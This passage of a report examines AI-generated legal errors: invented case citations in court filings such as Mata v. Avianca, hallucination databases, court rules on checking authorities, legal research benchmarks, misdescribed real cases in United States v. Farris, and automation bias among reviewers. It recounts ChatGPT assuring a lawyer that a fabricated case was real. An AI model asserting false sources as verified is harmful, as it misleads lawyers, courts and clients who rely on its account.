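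A valid verdict may also cover only part of an answer. If the policy has no variable for pay and the chatbot writes, "Yes, you qualify, and your leave will be fully paid", the service can validate the first claim and return "no translations" for the second. If the application shows only the word "valid", users would not know that the claim about pay was unchecked.

A statement that correctly passes a logic check can still mislead readers. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people routinely infer more from a statement than it logically implies. If an employee is entitled only to unpaid leave, "You can take parental leave or unpaid leave" is valid in formal logic because one of the two is true, but most employees would take it to mean that they can choose. The paper suggests having a language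 model look for such readings after the solver has finished, since models tend to make the same inferences as people.

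## Invented citations in court filings

Amazon's service checks a chatbot's answers against a document the customer has supplied. A lawyer writing a court filing has to find the relevant law first, and a language model asked for help may supply cases that don't exist. Lawyers now call these hallucinations, as AI researchers do.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers only two years to sue. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused this deadline. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT.

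Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion of June 22, 2023 describes Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy suspended the time limit. It gave a general answer, so he asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. None of these requests allowed for the possibility that no such cases existed. ChatGPT produced some, and at least six of the decisions in the resulting brief were completely invented, according to Charlotin's public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

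Schwartz tried to check the cases. One didn't turn up in the firm's research service, but it hadn't occurred to Schwartz that ChatGPT could make up a case. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were in the major legal databases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cited cases. When Judge Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, mainly because of what the lawyers did after Avianca had raised the problem, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted what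 they had done at that point.

### Why a model invents a case

One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The numbers refer to page 1339 in volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, and the parentheses give the court and the year. Every part is plausible, since China Southern is a real airline, the Eleventh Circuit is a real appeals court, and volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019. A model can learn these patterns from the citations in its training text.

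However, no pattern determines which case is on page 1339. That is an isolated fact, like a telephone number, and a model that hasn't retained it can only guess. The guess has the same format as a real citation and reads just as smoothly.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked early models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as which court had decided a case or who had written the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on prominent cases, which appear more often in training text. They were also poor at predicting their own errors and often accepted false assumptions in a question, so asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation was a bad test.

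Those figures are out of date, because the models in that study answered from memory, whereas current assistants can often search a database of real judgments first. But they don't always search, and users don't always know whether they have.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because there was little data on how common the problem was. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

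Vaquill counted the US entries in the October data by type of party. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involved others, such as experts and judges. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 decisions worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. It also includes only decisions in which a court discussed the matter, so it misses false citations that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws after the other side spots them but before the judge writes anything. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Many lower courts elsewhere don't publish their decisions at all.

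The total may also be too high as a count of AI errors. Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but makes exceptions for some in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, 466 list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Some entries record only a warning rather than a sanction.

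The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases that reached 100 entries in October 2026. About 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

### Two false citations of unknown origin

In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases didn't exist and that the checking had been inadequate, but couldn't explain how they got into the brief. The lawyer also said that no generative AI had been used to write that section. The court never determined where the citations came from. It struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

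Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its AI incident tracker, which is separate from Charlotin's. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude cases in which the court hasn't established where a false citation came from.

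The denial doesn't settle where the false citation came from either. It covered only the writing of the section, and a false citation can come from the research. The origin made no difference to the court, because a lawyer has to verify authorities whether or not AI was involved.

### The Crown prosecutor's case

A person can also pick up an invented case without meaning to use AI, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. This appears to have happened at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales.

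The CPS had decided to charge a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and wrote up the reasons. The document referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a decision that doesn't exist.

The judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), does not explain how the citation got in. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) relays the *Guardian*'s understanding that it came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. Its policy requires human checks of AI output, but someone who is just searching the web can easily overlook a policy on AI.

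The prosecutor could have caught the error by trying to open the decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor could also have caught it before confirming the prosecution on April 27, as could the CPS before it sent the document to the boy's lawyers on October 7. His lawyers found it. By October 15, the prosecutor had signed a witness statement that called the citation a mistake. The false citation had been in the file for almost six months by then, and it might have stayed there if the boy hadn't gone to court.

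According to the witness statement, the prosecutor had meant to cite *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles in the document weren't in that case either and were wrong in law. They asked to add this to their challenge.

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the High Court called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. Several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge on October 29 and announced no action over the false citation.

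This is defensible as a ruling on the prosecution, since a sound legal principle is still sound when someone cites an invented case for it. But it also means the decision was acceptable partly by luck. If the search summary had misstated the law as well as the source, the same people would have had the same chances to notice.

In an earlier case, an extradition appeal, the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities in its grounds of opposition, and a junior barrister carried them over into another document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The junior barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The barristers then left them out of their main written argument without telling the court that they were false.

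### Who has to check

The courts in these cases could criticize the lawyers under existing law. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long made anyone who presents a document to the court responsible for its legal arguments. That person certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Castel applied the rule to Mata's lawyers because an invented opinion isn't existing law. The rule limits any sanction to what is needed to deter similar conduct.

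Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how the American Bar Association's model ethics rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking is necessary depends on the tool and the task, and managers of law firms are told to set clear policies. The opinion is guidance, and state authorities decide whether to discipline a lawyer. The flexible standard makes sense for a task like summarizing a long file, but checking that a case exists is so easy that there is little reason to check only some of the citations.

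The English rule is more specific, requiring lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research. The High Court set out this duty in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of proceedings. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had trusted research by the client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

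The Florida Supreme Court adopted its rule on May 28, 2026, because it wanted one approach for the whole state after several trial courts had introduced their own requirements to disclose AI use. Under *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Florida Supreme Court, 2026), everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15 and, as the ABA Journal points out, applies to both lawyers and self-represented people.

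| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Lawyers and self-represented people in US federal civil cases | Make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports their arguments | Fines, payment of the other side's legal fees, other orders |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers, as guidance | Check AI output as far as the tool and task require | None under the opinion itself, but states can discipline lawyers under their own rules |
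| *Ayinde* | Lawyers in England and Wales | Check AI research against authoritative sources, including research by others | Public criticism, costs, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings, referral to the police |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Anyone who signs a filing in Florida's courts | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, attorney fees |

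Florida's wording has a practical advantage over Rule 11 because it lists facts that a filer can check one citation at a time. It also avoids any argument about whether the filer used AI, which *State v. Smith* shows can be impossible to settle. However, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a special rule requiring a certificate about AI use and decided against it.

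The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* sets out duties for lawyers, so it does little about people without a lawyer, who make up most of Lee's collection. It also didn't prevent the error in *R v J* ten months later.

Some penalties fall mainly on the client. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from earlier in 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a brief with numerous false citations, referred the lawyer for discipline and dismissed the husband's appeal, so he lost the chance to have it heard. Oregon's highest court also dismissed a petition over invented citations in June, according to *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026).

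### Whether sanctions have helped

For the first three years there was little sign that warnings were deterring lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 US database entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The early figures are probably incomplete because the database didn't exist yet, and lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly. Still, *Mata* was famous enough that anyone who read the legal press had been warned. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite news stories, training courses and appeals from judges.

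The numbers have since begun to fall. Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

The latest figures probably exaggerate the decline. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, yet it had only 117 from the whole fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries must therefore belong to earlier quarters, and the counts for recent months will keep rising as Charlotin finds more decisions. The counts for the first two quarters should be the most complete, and they show a drop of only 6%. Courts also take time to rule, so decisions from this autumn may concern briefs from the spring or earlier.

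Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers' share of US entries was about 40% at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and 39% in October. If fear of punishment were the main cause of the decline, that share should have shrunk noticeably, since only lawyers can lose their licences. The nearly steady share fits Charlotin's explanation better, though four months is a short time and many of the added decisions were about older filings.

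The sanctions are often mild. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers include a sum above $1, and the median of those is $3,000. The largest is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court in that case found that deleting the false citations but leaving the legal claims they had supported was a coverup. New York judges have generally not imposed large fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

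Judges also tend to punish lawyers for how they respond after the error comes to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months, and also said that an early admission might have helped. This approach gives lawyers more reason to admit an error than to check their citations before filing.

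Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases of invented citations, all things considered. Lee still considers the problem significant, and had expected better technology to have solved it by now. The few thousand known decisions are a tiny share of the world's litigation, but each one takes up the time of a court and an opponent, and the check that would have prevented it usually takes a minute or two.

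### What citation lookup can catch

Software can do much of that check. Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, runs a free database of court records called CourtListener. Its Citation Lookup tool takes a citation and opens the case it points to. A version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. Some AI assistants can also connect to CourtListener and look up cases while they write, which should prevent many invented citations. Charlotin has also built a commercial checker called PelAIkan.

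A citation-checking tool has to compare the case name as well as the citation number. Another invented decision in *Mata* was *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121. The decision that actually begins on that page is *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, which has nothing to do with airlines. A program that checked only whether a case begins on that page would have accepted the citation, but anyone who opened the decision would have seen the mistake.

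Searching for a case name alone can also mislead, because judges quote invented citations when they criticize them. A search for *Varghese* now leads to genuine court decisions that mention the invented case. The UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent these citations so that readers can recognize them.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. The citation may contain a typing error, or the database may not have the decision. Whoever is preparing the filing then has to search elsewhere, and shouldn't file the citation until they have the text of the decision.

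A successful lookup also doesn't show that the case is still good law. Courts overturn decisions, and checking for this requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case. The established ones require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks also warns that a lookup can't detect when a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support. For example, a lookup would have stopped *R v J* but accepted *R v JTB*, the real case that the prosecutor offered in its place, even though the boy's lawyers said that the principles weren't in it.

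## Legal tools that cite real cases wrongly

Many legal research tools now search a database of judgments before they answer, so their citations usually lead to real decisions. Checking that a cited case exists can't catch most of the remaining mistakes. The decision may not support the claim, may no longer be good law, or may come from a court that the judge doesn't have to follow.

### How retrieval works

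Searching first and then writing from the results is called retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps:

1. Software turns the user's question into a search.
2. The search returns the passages that match best, either because they share words with the question or because a model rates their meaning as similar.
3. Software places these passages in the language model's prompt, next to the question.
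4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

Newer tools let the model repeat the search and open whole judgments before it answers.

Retrieval reduces invented cases because the model can copy a citation from a document instead of guessing which case starts on a given page. It also makes the answers much better. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on legal research questions with and without search tools. Every model with tools beat every model without them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly with the tools and 8.7% without.

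But a search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, not by their legal authority. Suppose the seller whose bricks came a day late asks whether one day's delay lets a buyer cancel. The judgment about the wedding flowers will match closely, although its facts differ in the way that matters. The closest match may even be a paragraph where the judge sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it.

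Old law matches a search query just as well as current law. For three decades, American courts tested abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but the opinions applying it are still in the databases. The best match may also come from the wrong court. A federal trial judge in Kentucky must follow the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, but not the Fifth.

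### The first test of commercial tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools that lawyers were paying for in 2024. They put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and the general model GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't quietly drop any later.

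The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) defines a hallucination as an answer that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a claim. This definition covers much more than invented cases. infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024) quotes the researchers' term for the second type, "misgrounded", which means that the tool describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. A misgrounded answer can still lead a lawyer to the right advice, but it could embarrass a lawyer who puts the citation in a brief.

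By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, reports slightly over 34% for Westlaw and the same rate for Ask Practical Law AI as for Lexis. Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately, and on about a quarter it neither hallucinated nor gave an accurate answer.

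Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, objected that the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said wasn't meant for general research into case law. The researchers then added the Westlaw tool, which did worse. A better objection is that the researchers wrote the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates probably overstate how often a lawyer would have met an error in ordinary work.

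The figures are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to describe earlier versions of the products. The study is still good evidence that a tool can search a professional database and misreport what it finds.

### Later tests

The company Vals AI published a more favorable result in October 2025. It gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the tools were at least as accurate as human lawyers.

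None of the market leaders appeared in that report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw, the published results will tend to make the tools look better than they are. The results also don't show whether the products in the Stanford study had improved.

*Legal Research Bench*, also from Vals AI, applies a much stricter standard. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions, spending about four hours on each, and listed the points a correct answer must contain, which average just over nine per question. An answer passes only if it includes every point and each link leads to the authority the model names.

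Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the points but passed only 42.9% of the questions. If its errors had been independent, 85% accuracy on about nine points per question would have given a pass rate of about 23%, so its errors evidently clustered on some of the questions.

One question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. Under Virginia law it must keep paying, because payments in this type of lease don't depend on the condition of the goods. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the question. Claude cited eight real authorities but left out one required point, while Kimi made 174 tool calls and included every point but cited no authority.

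Bad links were a minor problem across all the models. Only 4.3% of answers contained every required point but failed because of a source. On 29.5% of the questions, the models missed at least one of the points the attorneys weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion. So a program that checked only whether sources existed would have passed most of the bad answers.

The models did worst on questions where authorities conflicted or several had to fit together, passing 20.4% of those and 29.9% of the rest. The gap was smaller, but still there, after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of required points and sources. A search can find two rules that both seem to apply, but someone still has to make the choice between them that Linna and Linna describe.

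The language model GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, its pass-or-fail grades matched the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with each other. The study has no score for lawyers answering the same questions, so the 42.9% doesn't show that the models are worse than people.

Newer models do better on the same questions. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 55.8%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.3% but cost $0.59 and $23.06 per question, respectively.

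Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that attorneys preferred CoCounsel Legal's answers to expert-written ones on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. Each task would take a lawyer about six hours, and CoCounsel took less than eight minutes. However, the company was testing its own product, and a preference rate doesn't measure how bad the worst answers were.

### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes an earlier use of CoCounsel that went wrong. John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug-trafficking case in Kentucky, then appealed the judge's decision to raise his sentencing level by two for playing a leadership role. The appeal judges became suspicious of the briefs by his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, partly because the first one's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the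 sources cited.

Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it, but didn't adequately check the authorities. The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel had opened the cases before it described them, so the fault could lie in the search or the writing.

All three sources were real. One was the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and the other two were Sixth Circuit decisions. In the case of *United States v. Washington*, the error developed like this:

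1. **The holding.** In 2013 the Sixth Circuit *upheld* an increase for the defendant's role under section 3B1.1 of the Guidelines, the section that the judge had applied to Farris.
2. **The description.** The brief says that the court had "reversed role enhancements on similar facts" and names *Washington* as the example.
3. **The quotation.** The brief has the court say that helping with an offense isn't enough without decision-making authority. The judges couldn't find this sentence, or anything close to it, in *Washington*, or anywhere else.
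4. **The conclusion.** The brief uses *Washington* as a reason to reverse the increase for Farris. If the facts really were similar, the case would help the prosecution.

The error in citing the second decision, *United States v. Anthony*, is harder to catch. According to the brief, the court threw out an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The court actually threw it out because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved, and the defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor. The counting rule also belongs to subsection (a) of section 3B1.1, whereas Farris's increase came under subsection (c).

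| Check | *Washington* | *Anthony* |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the citation | Misses the error, because the case exists | Misses the error, because the case exists |
| Checking a citator | Misses it, because the problem isn't a later ruling | Misses it for the same reason |
| Searching the opinion for the quotation | Finds that the quotation is false | Finds that the quotation is false |
| Reading how the case ended | Catches the error, because the court upheld the increase | Misses it, because the court did throw out the increase |
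| Reading the court's reasons | Catches it | Catches it |

Software can do the quotation search quickly, but the search works only because the draft used quotation marks. If CoCounsel had paraphrased, the brief would have been just as wrong about both cases, and there would have been no quotations to search for.

*Anthony* also shows why a lawyer who finds a quotation in an opinion still has to check whether it is a binding part of the decision or one of the judge's asides. Linna and Linna list separating the two among the difficulties of legal reasoning. Even if the quotation had been genuine, the sentence about supervision would have been an aside that no later court had to follow, because the defendant had conceded the role and the result depended on the counting method.

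The court wrote that citing real authorities didn't excuse Howe. It refused to pay for Howe's work on the appeal, referred the matter for possible discipline and ordered a new lawyer to start the briefs again. Howe had responded promptly and candidly, and the court had no record of earlier misconduct in a 40-year career. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, now has to wait longer for a decision.

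### Errors in AI-written briefs

In November 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a benchmark in which models write legal briefs. Hicks reports that Harvey built it from court opinions in CourtListener and filings in RECAP, an archive of federal court records. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener for case law. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. The cases they cited were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

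Harvey has a commercial interest in these results, because evidence that general models make subtle legal mistakes helps it sell a specialized product. Its annual recurring revenue has passed $400 million, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes an earlier set of case-law problems that Harvey chose because leading models couldn't solve them, even with web search. A set like that is useful for tracking progress but doesn't show how often models fail on everyday work. The three kinds of error in the briefs are therefore a better guide to what to look for than to how common such errors are.

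Outside companies have published scores for Harvey's broader Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests a different skill: working from supplied documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 such tasks, and a system scores zero on a task if its work contains a hallucination serious enough to mislead the reader. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the individual criteria but scored only 20.8% on whole tasks. Vals AI's version, which is scored somewhat differently, had a top result of 27.1% (Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026)).

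Astra for Law averaged 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, or about one in every 33 tasks, so they explain little of its low score. A lawyer who compared the tools only by the share of criteria met would have chosen the worse one, Muse Spark 1.3, which met slightly more (96.0%) but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%.

A citator tracks later rulings, so it should flag decisions that courts have set aside. Free Law Project is testing its free citator on a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to build.

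A lawyer still has to check which part of a decision a citator's warning applies to. If a higher court reversed the decision only on the amount of damages, a lawyer can often still cite it on liability. A citator can also fail to warn that a decision's rule has been replaced if a new statute, rather than a later case, replaced it.

When asked directly whether a rule is still good law, models do about as well as on other legal questions. In *Legal Research Bench*, they passed 28.7% of the questions that depended on this, compared with 27.2% overall. When writing a brief, however, a model has to check each case without being asked.

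**Needless concessions.** Conceding a point can be good tactics, as in *Anthony*, where the defendant conceded the leading role and won on the counting method. If a model copied that approach into a new brief for Farris, it would concede the whole appeal, because Farris's role is the only thing in dispute. Every citation in that brief could be real, current and correctly described, and only someone who knew what Farris was appealing against would notice the mistake.

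**Dropped arguments.** When a draft leaves out an argument, there is no text to check. A reviewer can list the arguments in the earlier filings and see which ones the new draft omits, and software could prepare that list. But good lawyers also drop weak arguments on purpose to keep the court's attention on the strong ones. Whether an omission is a mistake depends on the argument's strength and on what the client wants from the case.

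## How well human reviewers catch errors

Only someone who knows the case can tell whether a dropped argument matters, and most other checks on AI output also end with a person reading it. Two US federal judges had such reviews in place in the summer of 2025, but both had to withdraw error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with AI.

### Two withdrawn court orders

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, a defense lawyer wrote to the court about mistakes in it. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The mistakes included invented quotations, quotations attributed to the wrong source and misstated case outcomes. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission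 or disclosure, against both the judge's and the law school's rules.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the second order on July 20. News From The States reports that it temporarily blocked a state law banning diversity programs in public schools. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the public court file for a draft. The defendants asked for corrections, and the court replaced the order on July 23.

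Both judges wrote, in almost the same words, that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool. They said the order on the docket was an early draft that had skipped this process, so no reviewer had a chance to catch the errors. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft reached the docket. The lawyers in the two cases found the mistakes, within three days in Mississippi and after 22 days in New Jersey.

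The usual review would probably have caught some of these errors, but someone has to read the decision itself to find a misstated outcome, like that of *Washington* in the Farris brief. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals's corrected opinion reached the same result in August. A reader who checked only the result would therefore have found nothing wrong with the first version.

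Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but only by word of mouth. Neals has now put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of draft opinions. A written rule makes clear what the judge allows, but the intern had already ignored the law school's strict policy. The rule also can't keep AI out of chambers altogether because, as Neals points out, ordinary research tools and the citation checker now have AI built in. The clerks have to verify the checker's work.

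Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This makes a missing case obvious and gives the judge the text to read, but it wouldn't expose every error. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and references to people who didn't appear in the case among the faults in the two orders. A reviewer has to check the statute and the court file to find those errors.

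### The courts' own guidance

On July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, the federal judiciary sent its judges and staff interim guidance on AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarized in a letter to Grassley. The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and recommends extreme caution when using it on new legal questions. Users remain accountable for their work under the guidance, and should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it.

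The courts declined to release the task force's text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. It was still unpublished in September 2026, when InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* relayed a Reuters report on the task force. The task force has identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and it expects to present further work within a year. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a separate effort to write court rules for AI has stalled and that officials are close to shelving it.

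Many judges have had little help putting the advice into practice. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of respondents said nobody had offered them AI training or that they didn't know whether anyone had. Nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI use in their chambers.

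### Automation bias

A reviewer who does read the draft may be too ready to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of the research, describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, a lawyer might see that every citation passed a lookup and not notice that one of the cases held the opposite of what the draft claims.

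People's tendency to defer to automated advice is older than language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

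How often people accept incorrect AI advice varies considerably with the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification themselves before seeing an AI's advice. They switched to an incorrect recommendation in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. These fairly low rates may be partly due to participants having already committed to an answer. The study also covers only errors of commission.

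The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Correcting legal work can take a lot of effort, because a lawyer who rejects a cited case has to find another one or rewrite the argument.

Fluent prose may make the bias stronger. Readers often treat typos and clumsy sentences as signs of careless work, and a language model removes these signs without necessarily removing the mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who got fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. A "verified" label could similarly encourage errors of omission. If a chatbot's answer includes the word "valid", or a paper comes with Lean code, a reader may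 stop looking at the parts that the check didn't cover. Both effects are plausible, but none of these experiments measured how many more errors reviewers miss because of good prose or a label.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee certain systems can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. Awareness alone seems a weak protection. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. A judge could do this by noting what a case held before reading an AI draft's description of it. Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

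### Errors that law students left in their work

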